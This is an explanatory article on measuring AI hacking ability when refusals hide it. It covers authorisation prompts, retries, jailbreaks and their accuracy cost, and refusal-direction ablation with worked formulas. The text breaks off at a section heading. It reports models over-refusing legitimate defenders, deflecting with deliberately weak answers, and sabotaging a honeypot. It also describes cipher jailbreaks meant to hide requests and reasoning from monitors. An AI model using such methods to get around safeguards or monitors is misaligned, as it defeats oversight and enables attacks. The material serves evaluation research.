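# Removing refusals to measure AI hacking ability: jailbreaks, refusal ablation and fine-tuning

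## Why refusals distort a measured hacking score

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have become good at hacking. A model connected to a command line can read a program's source code, find a flaw and write a second program that exploits it, without human guidance between steps. A model that works this way is called an agent. AI companies, government institutes and security firms test new models on such tasks. The scores inform decisions about whether and on what terms to release a model, and estimates of how long defenders have before attackers get an equally capable one.

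AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, including many hacking requests. A model that fails a hacking task may therefore lack the skill or may have refused to try, and it scores zero either way. If the model has the skill but refused, an attacker who gets around the refusal can use that skill, and anyone who read the zero as inability will have underestimated the danger.

A model can score near zero because it refuses or because it lacks the skill, and one experiment found both. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on twenty small practice websites, each with a planted security hole. They first served the sites from the test machine itself and measured how often each model broke in. They then served the same sites under the web addresses of real organisations and measured how often each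 model refused. Their "utility" score multiplies the break-in rate from the first test by the share of sites the model did not refuse in the second. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0% and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B scored 2%. GPT-5.2 did very well on the locally served sites but refused every site with a real address. Nemotron refused 3% of those sites, and it scored low mostly because it could not do the work. It garbled its commands or quit early.

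### Attempt rate and success rate

A raw score on a hacking test is the product of two quantities:

score = attempt rate × success rate among attempted tasks

A model's attempt rate is the share of tasks it seriously tries to solve. Suppose a model refuses 30 of the 100 tasks in a test, tries the other 70 and solves 28. Its attempt rate is 70%, and its success rate among attempts is 28/70, or 40%. Its raw score is the product of the two, 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, or 28%.

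What would the model have scored if it had tried everything? The 28 solved tasks count in any case. The 30 refused ones could add anything from nothing to 30. So the true figure lies somewhere from 28% to 58%, and the test results alone cannot narrow it. Write *a* for the attempt rate, *s* for the success rate on attempted tasks and *q* for the unknown success rate on the refused ones:

full-effort score = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

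Since *q* can be anything from 0 to 1, the range is always exactly as wide as the refusal rate.

The success rate among attempts, 40%, is a good estimate of the full-effort score only if *q* = *s*, meaning the refused tasks are about as hard as the rest. There is little reason to expect that. A model may refuse the tasks that go furthest towards a working attack, which may well be the hardest ones too. If it would have solved only a fifth of them, the full-effort score is 34%. It may instead refuse quite easy tasks because the requests are crudely worded, and if it would have solved four fifths of those, the score is 52%.

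The tasks a model attempts can be a very unrepresentative sample. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) made three separate requests about each of 430 vulnerable programs: explain the flaw, build a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and build an exploit that gives an attacker something valuable. With Anthropic's filters in place, Claude Opus 5.5 complied with some of the requests for explanations but none of those for proofs of concept or exploits. When it complied, it succeeded 78.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the older Opus 4.8 on the less risky requests. This is decent evidence that Opus 5.5 is good at spotting a flaw in a file it has been pointed to, but it provides no evidence about whether the model can write an exploit.

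Saebo and colleagues could check the answers to only 401 of their 1,290 requests, so the 78.1% applies to that subset, while their compliance rates cover the whole benchmark. Multiplying the 78.1% by a compliance rate gives a meaningless number, because the identity holds only when both factors come from the same tasks.

Jones and colleagues had a way round the selection problem, because they measured skill on the very same sites with the provocation, the real web address, taken away. Dividing their utility scores by the share of sites not refused recovers that skill:

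| Model | Refused | Utility score | Skill on the local machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 74% | about 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 24% | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 13% | about 87% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 2% | about 2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's utility score is nearly six times Claude Opus 4.5's, but the two are about equal in skill. Unfortunately, a harmless version of a hacking task is easy to make for a toy website but much harder to imagine for, say, an exploit against a real browser.

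### Refusals in the weights and blocks around them

A model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and gives users access through an interface that the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

Refusal training is a model-level safeguard: it changes the weights, so a copy of the weights includes it. The provider runs system-level safeguards around the model, so a copy of the weights does not include them. These safeguards are classifiers (separate AI systems that inspect requests or answers and block some of them), monitors, and controls over who gets an account.

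Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's cyber classifiers. Anthropic trains these classifiers to sort cyber requests into four categories. They are meant to block ransomware and other malware outright. They also block exploit development, penetration testing (authorised break-ins) and bug bounties, although Anthropic accepts that these are ordinary work for security professionals. Debugging, patching and log analysis should mostly get through. Anthropic sets the boundary with a safety margin, so it knowingly turns away some legitimate defenders. It also uses safety training in the model, access controls and later monitoring. An exploit-writing test would presumably give very different scores for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though they share the same weights.

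Blocks around the model can account for nearly all the refusals that an outside tester sees. Saebo and colleagues recorded 5,614 refusals by closed models, and 5,586 of them (99.5%) came from the provider's filters or from an automatic switch to another model. For GPT-6 Astra, 863 of 865 refusals came immediately. It therefore scored zero on the riskier requests, where the three open-weight models in the study succeeded on 59% to 64%. This difference does not show which model is better at hacking, or how cautious GPT-6 Astra's own training has made it, because the filter acted before the model could answer or refuse.

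The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that only safeguards in the model itself still apply to someone who holds the weights, because monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access. Refusal training survives release, but it is often easy to reverse, and some open-weight models have little of it to begin with. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai but also has reason to know what safeguards on such a model look like.

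### The main kinds of test

Question sets are the oldest and simplest kind of test. They measure what a model knows about security, often by multiple choice, and a model that refuses a question loses credit only for that question.

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into or take apart a small system and retrieve a hidden string as proof of success. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has built a benchmark, CTF-Archive, from 285 difficult challenges of this type. Jones and colleagues include such challenges among the tasks a model should always agree to do, because they are openly games.

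Other benchmarks use flaws in real software. CyberGym tests how well models can find known vulnerabilities, and GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). ExploitBench tests a later stage of an attack. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model gets a vulnerable build of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark covers 41 such flaws and awards up to 16 flags for each, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code on the machine. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 57.2% of the available flags, and GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, captured 21.4%. CAISI had the closed models' outer filters switched off for these runs.

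Cyber ranges, the longest tests, are simulated networks in which the model must carry out an attack of many steps, each depending on the one before. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Models do much worse on these tests than on short tasks. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of its multi-stage scenarios, although the model often finished the reconnaissance or an early stage of the break-in.

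A model can refuse one kind of test and attempt another. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 single-message requests that CAISI wrote with an openly malicious purpose. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which are worded technically but involve work at least as useful to an attacker. Jones and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to attack any of the toy websites under a real address, but never refused when they injected the same vulnerabilities into the pages of real production websites. An attempt rate therefore describes a model only under one test's wording and setting, and applying it to another test is guesswork.

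### How a refusal appears in the results

Explicit refusals are the easiest to count. In the experiment with the practice websites, GPT-5.1 Codex Max gave the same one-line apology every time, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the US computer-crime statute and pointed out that the address belonged to a real site. Saebo and colleagues made refusals even easier to count by telling each model to print a fixed marker whenever it declined for safety reasons. They also logged any policy message from the provider and read the remaining transcripts of runs that ended without a submission or other explanation. For one DeepSeek model, they had to read three of 1,290 transcripts.

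Deflection, where a model answers a nearby question, stays vague or makes a deliberately weak attempt, is harder to catch. Whether it counts as refusal depends on the grader's rule. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts only explicit unwillingness as refusal in its biology tests. Under such a rule, a deflecting model is recorded as having tried and failed, so its attempt rate is too high and its success rate too low, and the raw score doesn't show the error. CAISI partly addresses this for its malicious requests by counting how many of the keywords expected in a useful answer appear in the response. This catches answers that comply in form but have no substance, but it can't distinguish a model that is holding back from one that doesn't know the answer.

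An agent may also start work and then stop, or be stopped by a filter, partway through. Saebo and colleagues measured how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the models had processed before a refusal. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 262, so it had barely begun. Opus 4.8 averaged 246,873 and GPT-5.6 Terra 367,169. In twelve cases, these last two left a working proof of concept or exploit in their workspace that an attacker could have used, even though the run ended in a refusal.

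A simple yes or no for "attempted" doesn't capture stops like these. CAISI instead records how many messages a model completes before it is blocked or refuses, up to a limit of 300. On ExploitBench, a run cut short by a refusal can still keep the flags it has already captured, so it may get a middling score rather than a zero. On a cyber range, the refusal looks like a stall. AISI already warns that it cannot tell from its results whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan, and a late refusal would be a third possible cause. Refusals were probably a minor cause in AISI's own tests of open-weight models, because they rarely got in the way of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model occasionally refused short tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and AISI got past these refusals by asking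 a few more times.

### A comparison that refusals cut short

In 2026 SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, compared GLM-5.2 with leading closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays the results from TechCrunch. GLM-5.2 reportedly refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

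The attempt rate for GLM-5.2 was then 100%, so its raw score was its success rate. Opus 4.7 attempted too few tasks to yield a score. If a model refused every task, the range from the worked example would stretch from 0% to 100%. The Next Web also puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on cyber and biology tasks. That may well be right, since AISI's own tests put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the closed frontier. But the claim about hacking needs other evidence where Opus 4.7 is concerned, because Opus 4.7 has no score on that benchmark.

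GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, but that result doesn't extend to other tasks, since the model turned down many of CAISI's openly malicious requests. The report attributes the other refusals to Opus 4.7, but Anthropic's filters may have caused many of them, judging by Saebo and colleagues' count for other closed models.

### Getting the refusals out of the way

An evaluator can use several methods to get past a model's refusals and measure the hacking ability they may hide. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, without changing its weights. Refusal ablation, also known as abliteration, finds and removes a direction in the model's internal activations that separates the requests it refuses from those it answers. Refusal-removing fine-tuning trains the model further until it complies.

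The developer of a closed model can avoid refusals more easily. It can test a helpful-only model, a version it trained to follow instructions without refusal training, or it can switch off the classifiers for the test. Switching off the classifiers removes only system-level safeguards, so any refusals trained into the weights remain.

Suppose an evaluator uses one of these methods to remove refusals from the model that scored 28%, and it then scores 35%. The gain may be small because the 30 refused tasks were mostly hard ones. Or the procedure may have damaged the model's ability, and the model would have scored 45% without refusals or damage. It is also unclear which attackers the 35% represents. A criminal who downloads the weights may use cruder methods than the evaluator did, or may use better ones and spend months on it. The 35% is an upper bound for an attacker with a given level of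 access and a given budget only if the evaluator drew at least as much hacking ability out of the model as that attacker could.

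## Prompting past refusals and what it costs in ability

An evaluator who meets a refusal can change the prompt before changing the model. Prompting requires few resources and no access to the weights, so it is often the only method available to outsiders testing a closed model. The mildest change is to tell the model that the work is authorised. An evaluator can also reword the request, send it again, or wrap it in a jailbreak. The further a prompt departs from a plain statement of the task, the more it may impair the model's performance. The new score may therefore still understate the model's ability, even if the model no longer refuses anything.

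### Stating authorisation

Penetration testers work with the permission of a system's owner, so it seems natural to tell a model that permission exists. This may have backfired on older chat models. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, so every refusal was a mistake. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. Campbell and colleagues searched the answers for typical phrases and counted open refusals, deflections and vague generic advice alike. By this count the models refused 12.2% of requests: Claude 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The wording of a request made a large difference:

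| Feature of the request | Refused with it | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| Statement of authorisation | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Statement of authorisation, among requests with attack vocabulary | 50.0% | 28.7% |

Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat claims of permission as a trick, since attackers make them too. But judging by the percentages, only about 140 requests contained a statement of authorisation, and the 50% figure is based on about ten. Students may also have mentioned their role more often when asking for something sensitive.

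The researchers tried to check this by rewriting requests without the statement, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But they describe rewriting the refused requests, and if they resent only those, the rate could not have risen. Some of the fall may be due to chance, because a model that refuses a request once does not always refuse it again. Resending the same requests unchanged would have shown how much of the fall was due to chance.

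Experiments with agents mostly found the opposite. In their hardest setting, Jones and colleagues sent agents to the unmodified websites of real organisations in government, healthcare, power and transport. The agents had to do reconnaissance and plan a vulnerability assessment within a stated scope and rules of engagement. Six of the eight models never refused. GPT-5.2, which had refused every task on toy sites under a real address, refused only 13% of these tasks.

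When the researchers asked the models afterwards why they had complied, their explanations mostly cited the scope and the rules. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model's account of its own behaviour can be made up, and 69% of the explanations cited a defensive purpose that was not in the prompt. Asking a model to plan an assessment is also a milder request than asking it to break in.

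In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models each try 100 times to break into a deliberately vulnerable server. The prompt described an authorised security assessment. If a model refused in its first two steps, the control program sent a reminder that the work was authorised. No model kept refusing after this reminder. Erdem did not test the models without the authorisation wording, so they might have attacked the server anyway.

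*Rouxii* (2026) found more of a contrast. The open models it tested declined openly offensive instructions given in isolation, but inside an authorised-test workflow they sabotaged a honeypot (a decoy that defenders set up to catch attackers) in up to 99% of the relevant decisions. The workflow also gave them step-by-step operational instructions, so the authorisation may explain only part of the difference.

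In *Beyond Refusal*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that a newer model produced fewer usable patches when told the work was authorised. They asked Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B to repair 59 known flaws in Java programs, keeping the code and task the same but presenting the job as an ordinary code review, as an authorised security review, or as a review in professional security language. The model produced 32 usable patches with the ordinary wording, 13 with the authorised wording and 8 with the security language. A version with its refusals ablated produced 40 with the ordinary wording and averaged 40 with the other two, so those wordings don't seem to make the repairs themselves harder.

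Security wording also made some answers worse without preventing them, an effect that counting refusals would not detect. When Li and colleagues asked the original model to name the category of a flaw, it gave a usable answer about 97% of the time across the three wordings, but its accuracy fell from 23% with the ordinary wording to about 17% with each of the other two.

A model may react differently to a statement of authorisation when the task is an attack rather than defensive work such as repairing code. Still, an evaluator can't assume that the statement helps, or even that it does no harm. It makes sense to run some tasks with and without it on the model being tested, and to compare scores as well as refusals.

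### Rewording the request

Attack vocabulary is associated with nearly three times as many refusals, but replacing a word or two probably won't be enough to avoid them. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests a model would refuse. One classifier used only whether a request contained attack vocabulary or a statement of authorisation. Given one refused and one answered request, it ranked the refused one as more likely to be refused 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning did so 83% of the time. Refusals therefore seem to depend more on the overall meaning of a request than on particular words.

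Refusals also depend heavily on the subject of the request. The models refused 43.8% of the students' requests about system hardening (making a system harder to attack) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none of those about reading logs.

Rewording a prompt more thoroughly may change the task itself, for example from writing an exploit to explaining the flaw. It is therefore best for evaluators to keep the target, tools and grading the same and change only the surrounding text. In a capture-the-flag task, the model then still has to retrieve the same hidden string, however the exercise is described.

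Another common approach is to lead up to a request in stages, but this can reduce compliance. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 150 real questions from an online security forum. For 75 of the questions, it compared asking directly with a scripted conversation that moved through an explanation, a feasibility check and a limited demonstration before asking for another version. Full compliance fell from 74.2% with direct requests to 57.2% with the scripted conversation. Six models complied less often, while GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol complied more often. Many of the new refusals referred back to the earlier conversation, so some models may have detected where it was heading.

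### Trying again

A model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and accept it the next time. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again. If a model refuses a task with probability *r* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it refuses all of *k* attempts is

*r* × *r* × … × *r* = *r*ᵏ

Gemini 3 Flash refused 70% of the toy sites under real addresses. With five independent attempts at each site, it would refuse all five only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

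But a model with a 70% refusal rate may refuse every task 70% of the time, in which case retries work well, or it may always refuse the same 70% of tasks, in which case they are useless. Jones and colleagues ran each of the twenty sites five times, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each refused all 100 attempts, so retrying did not help with these models.

Retrying a refused request may work better in a new conversation than in the one where the model refused. Yang and colleagues tested eight models on 50 ambiguous requests, which could serve attackers or defenders. They also tested each request after an invented history in which the model had already refused or accepted it twice. The models complied with 75.3% of the requests when asked directly, 57.8% after the invented refusals and 81.0% after the invented acceptances. Even after an invented refusal, they complied with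 397 of 400 clearly harmless requests.

On these numbers, starting a new conversation seems to work better than arguing with a model that has just refused. But real refusals may not have quite the same effect as invented ones, and Erdem's reminders worked within the same conversation.

Each retry after a refusal also gives the model another chance to solve the task, so a model given five attempts should not be compared with a model given only one. A fair test repeats only the attempts that ended in refusal and stops once the model makes a serious attempt.

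An evaluator also has to check that apparent refusals are real. In an earlier draft, Erdem put Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate at 42%, which made it look like the most reluctant of the four models. The full logs showed that the supposed refusals were 91 error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers, which cut short 39 of the model's 100 runs. In the other 61 runs, the model exploited everything on the target server.

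### The jailbreak tax

If milder prompts fail, an evaluator can turn to jailbreaks. They include role play, text in cipher, translation into other languages, long runs of example exchanges, and automated searches that keep altering the prompt until the model complies. Most give the model something to do or to think about besides the task. The loss of performance that results is the jailbreak tax:

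jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly without a jailbreak and 60% with one, the tax is 20/80, or 25%.

The trouble is that the baseline is the accuracy the model would have if it did not refuse, which is exactly what its refusals hide. It is also hard to grade an answer to a truly dangerous question. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used school mathematics problems, competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions in biology, and they built in the refusals in three ways:

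- They put a standing instruction in the prompt that told Llama 3.1 models not to answer questions on the subject.
- They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse such questions.
- They rewrote the school problems around subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse.

The problems rewritten to involve crime might have been harder simply because they were strange. To control for this, the researchers also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept a crime problem only if the model could solve its unicorn version.

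With the standing instruction, Llama 3.1 70B refused more than 99% of the school problems. Nikolić and colleagues then tried eight kinds of attack and graded the answers. The largest tax was 91%, from a jailbreak in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 94% of these problems, so losing 91% of that accuracy leaves it solving about 8%. Some of the loss may come from the rewriting model garbling the question. The researchers also ran a version that told the rewriting model to leave the question unchanged.

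Among the other attacks, an instruction that directly cancelled the ban did not reduce accuracy, and long runs of examples and fine-tuning had little effect on it. The model therefore still had its full ability when it refused, and the losses came from the particular jailbreaks.

A jailbreak's success at getting answers told the researchers nothing reliable about its tax. On the crime problems, two rewriting attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, yet jailbreaks cost the model up to 26% of its accuracy. This matters for anyone choosing a jailbreak for a test. Nikolić and colleagues compute the tax only over the questions that the model answers, so the raw score is

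raw score = baseline accuracy × share of questions answered × (1 − jailbreak tax)

Suppose a model's baseline score is 80%. A jailbreak that gets past refusals 99% of the time but lowers the model's success rate by a relative 50% gives a raw score of about 40%. One that works only 80% of the time but lowers the success rate by a relative 5% gives about 61%. An evaluator who picks the jailbreak with the fewest refusals would choose the first and underestimate the model's ability by more than with the second.

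### How much stronger models lose

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models fared no better. Most attacks reduced the ability of Llama 3.1 405B about as much as that of the 8B and 70B versions. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found the opposite with newer models. They tested five Claude models with 28 jailbreaks, most of which came from people trying to beat Anthropic's safeguards. Nineteen of the jailbreaks hide the request in some kind of cipher.

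The test questions came from five multiple-choice biology benchmarks. The models answer these questions without a jailbreak, so their scores without one serve as the baseline. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. They did the same for the baseline. The jailbreaks lowered scores by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort.

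Individual results differ considerably from the averages. The table shows the share of baseline accuracy that each model lost, calculated from the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues report. It also shows how many percentage points the models gained, without any jailbreak, when they could reason before answering. That gain is a rough measure of how much reasoning a benchmark requires.

| Benchmark | Gain from reasoning | Haiku 4.5 loss | Opus 4.6 loss (maximum thinking) |
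|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 1 point | 33% | 2% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 7 points | 30% | 0% |
| VCT (virology) | 7 points | 32% | 6% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 17 points | 31% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 25 points | 39% | 6% |

Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its accuracy on every benchmark, largely because it often failed to decode the question. Opus 4.6 lost a quarter of its accuracy on the cloning problems and an average of 3.5% on the other four benchmarks.

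Across all the models, the performance loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a complicated jailbreak uses some of the reasoning capacity the model needs for the task. They call the pattern suggestive because five benchmarks are very few and differ in other ways. Prompt length is one difference, since the cloning questions are already long and the median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to each, several times more than on any other benchmark. The large loss on those questions may be due as much to prompt length as to the reasoning they require.

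The strongest attack in the set reduced Opus 4.6's performance at maximum thinking by only about 2%, so a skilled attacker can get past refusals without losing much of the model's ability on questions like these. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on a jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe to release. This finding is more believable because the opposite result would have been more convenient for their employer.

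The kind of jailbreak probably explains much of why greater ability helped the Claude models and not the Llama models. A more capable model is better at decoding a cipher, which gives it back the original question. The worst attacks in the Llama experiments translated the request or had another model rewrite it, and a more capable model can't recover information that the rewriting has lost. The studies also differ in their scoring. Zhu and colleagues count every question, answered or not, and give each jailbreak ten chances to do well.

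In a test closer to real agent work, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 attempted thirty open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools, delegate work to other copies of itself and put together a final answer. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. With nine of the jailbreaks, its score fell by an average of 40%, to about 35%, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. Since this version had no refusal training to get past, the losses presumably came from the jailbreaks themselves.

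Zhu and colleagues call this result preliminary for two reasons. First, they told the agent to keep its thinking and instructions in cipher throughout, to hide the cipher attacks from an outside monitor, but it did so in only about 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher. A real monitor would have caught much of the rest. Second, they had to adapt jailbreaks for single questions to a long task, which involved many choices, so a more skilled attacker might lose much less performance. The attack that had lowered performance by only 2% on questions lowered it far more here, which they attribute to a poor fit with the agent's instructions.

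However, Nikolić and colleagues point out that AgentHarm, an earlier benchmark of harmful agent tasks, showed little loss of ability, though it used only one jailbreak.

### What may carry over to hacking

These losses were measured on mathematics, multiple-choice biology and thirty biology tasks for an agent, not on hacking. Applying them to a long attack on a computer network requires some argument, and the arguments support different conclusions.

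A jailbreak that slightly lowers a model's success on single questions could in principle make it much less likely to complete a long attack, because small losses compound over many steps. If a jailbreak made each of the 32 steps in AISI's range "The Last Ones" 2% less likely to succeed, the chance of completing them all would fall to 0.98³², or 52%, of what it was. With a loss of 7.7% at each step, it would fall to about 8% of what it was.

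This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the agent gets one chance at each step. In hacking, unlike on a multiple-choice test, the agent usually learns quickly that an attempt has failed, because the exploit produces an error or nothing at all, and it can try again. The jailbreak may also impair the agent mainly at the start. When Zhu and colleagues applied their ciphers without further instructions, the agent decoded the task once and then continued in plain text, and hacking agents may do the same.

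The loss of ability also depends on which defenses the jailbreak has to get past. Ciphers and similar disguises are used mainly to hide a request from the provider's classifiers. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers only has to get past the model's own refusals, and a simpler prompt may be enough. The 40% loss is therefore more relevant to an attacker who uses a company's monitored interface than to one who has the weights.

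A long attack, unlike a quiz, requires the jailbreak to keep working. Some closed models in the tests by Saebo and colleagues processed hundreds of thousands of tokens before a refusal ended the run. A prompt that gets an agent started may stop working once the target looks real or the next step looks destructive. The run then fails even though the model has lost no skill. The jailbreak tax doesn't include this kind of failure because it covers only the questions a model answers.

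A strong model with a light jailbreak probably loses a few percent on short hacking tasks. For long attacks, a loss anywhere from almost nothing to more than half seems possible. A 40% loss in a biology agent does not justify multiplying a hacking score by 1/0.6 to correct for lost ability.

### What jailbreaks did to GLM-5.2

CAISI tried jailbreaks on hacking requests but did not check whether the answers worked. Its 30 openly malicious requests covered planning attacks, writing exploits, sabotage and evading common defences. For each model, it tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and kept the most effective one. Even with the best jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and its answers tended to contain less of the relevant detail than they did without a jailbreak.

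This could be a jailbreak tax, where the jailbreak prompt distracts the model from giving a full answer. It could equally be a quiet refusal, where the model appears to comply but leaves out the substance. Either way, an evaluator who relied on these jailbreaks would have concluded that GLM-5.2 was a poor hacking assistant.

That opinion would have been wrong, since GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten ExploitBench tasks, which were worded in plain technical terms, without a jailbreak. GLM-5.2 did more dangerous work in response to ordinary wording than with the best of 30 jailbreaks. Ten tasks is a small sample. If CAISI chose them at random, a model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none. But open refusals probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's score on the full benchmark.

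The same may not hold for the closed models that CAISI compared it with, because the ability tests removed their outer filters but not the refusals trained into their weights. If Claude Mythos Preview declined some of the tasks, its true lead over GLM-5.2 is larger than the gap between their scores.

CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals by other means. It did not test any model with its refusals removed.

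### When prompting is enough

Prompting is enough if some ordinary professional wording gets the model to make a serious attempt at nearly every task. The evaluator has to check this by reading transcripts from the same tasks that produce the score, because a count of open refusals misses vague answers and half-hearted work. If 98% of the attempts are serious, refusals can lower the score by at most two percentage points, so there is little reason to use a more drastic method. GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench seems to be such a case, although CAISI reports only the refusals, not whether the other attempts were serious.

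When a jailbreak is necessary, the evaluator can measure how much it hurts performance on tasks the model attempts without it. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 28 of the other 70. With a jailbreak, it tries all 100 and solves 21 of the original 70 and 12 of the 30 it had refused. Its raw score rises from 28% to 33%, even though the jailbreak has made it solve a quarter fewer of the original 70 tasks.

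The 70 tasks didn't need the jailbreak. Keeping their original results and adding the 12 new successes gives 40%. If the jailbreak also reduced successes by 25% on the refused tasks, the model would have solved 12/0.75, or 16, of them without that reduction, and the estimate rises to 44%. The model has shown it can solve 40%, apart from the luck involved in any single run. The 44% estimate assumes the reduction is the same for both groups of tasks, but it may well be larger for the refused ones if they are longer or need more reasoning.

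Prompting is likely to understate ability when a model refuses every wording the evaluator tries, or complies only under a jailbreak that makes it much worse at other tasks. It may also understate ability in ways that are harder to notice, when the model quits late in a long attack or gives less detailed answers once the prompt mentions security. In these cases, the best score from prompting is a lower bound. To get a better estimate, the evaluator has to obtain a helpful-only version from the developer or remove the refusals from the weights.

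## How refusal-direction ablation works

Refusal ablation removes the refusal direction from the model's internal activations without changing the prompt. It requires a few hundred example requests but no training. It also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network, which processes each token's vector separately. Each of these parts calculates a new vector of the same length and adds it to the token's existing vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are called activations. After the last layer, the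 model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

A vector with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, just as a vector with two numbers is a point on a flat map. Researchers have found directions in this space that seem to correspond to concepts such as truth, sentiment and the language of a text. The dot product of an activation and a direction, calculated by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results, roughly measures how strongly the concept is present.

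### Finding the direction and removing it

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave each model 128 harmful requests, of the kind chat models normally refuse, and 128 harmless ones. They recorded the activations just after the end of each request, where the model is about to start its answer, and averaged them over each group. Call the average for the harmful requests μ and the average for the harmless ones ν. The refusal direction r is the difference between them, scaled to a length of 1:

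r = (μ − ν) / ‖μ − ν‖

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with μ = (4, 5) and ν = (1, 1). The difference μ − ν is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives r = (0.6, 0.8).

To remove r from an activation x, the evaluator calculates how far x extends along r and subtracts exactly that much:

x' = x − r(r·x)

For r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the dot product r·x is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2r = (1.2, 1.6) from x leaves the new activation x' = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The part of x at right angles to r is unchanged.

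In a real model, each combination of layer and token position after the request gives a candidate for r. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on 64 further requests. They chose the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. They then removed this direction at every layer and token.

Ablation also shifts the activations for harmless requests, though by less than for harmful ones. In the example, the harmful average extends 6.4 along r and the harmless average 1.4, and ablation sets both to zero. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes several later variants meant to limit this kind of side effect.

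### Editing activations or editing weights

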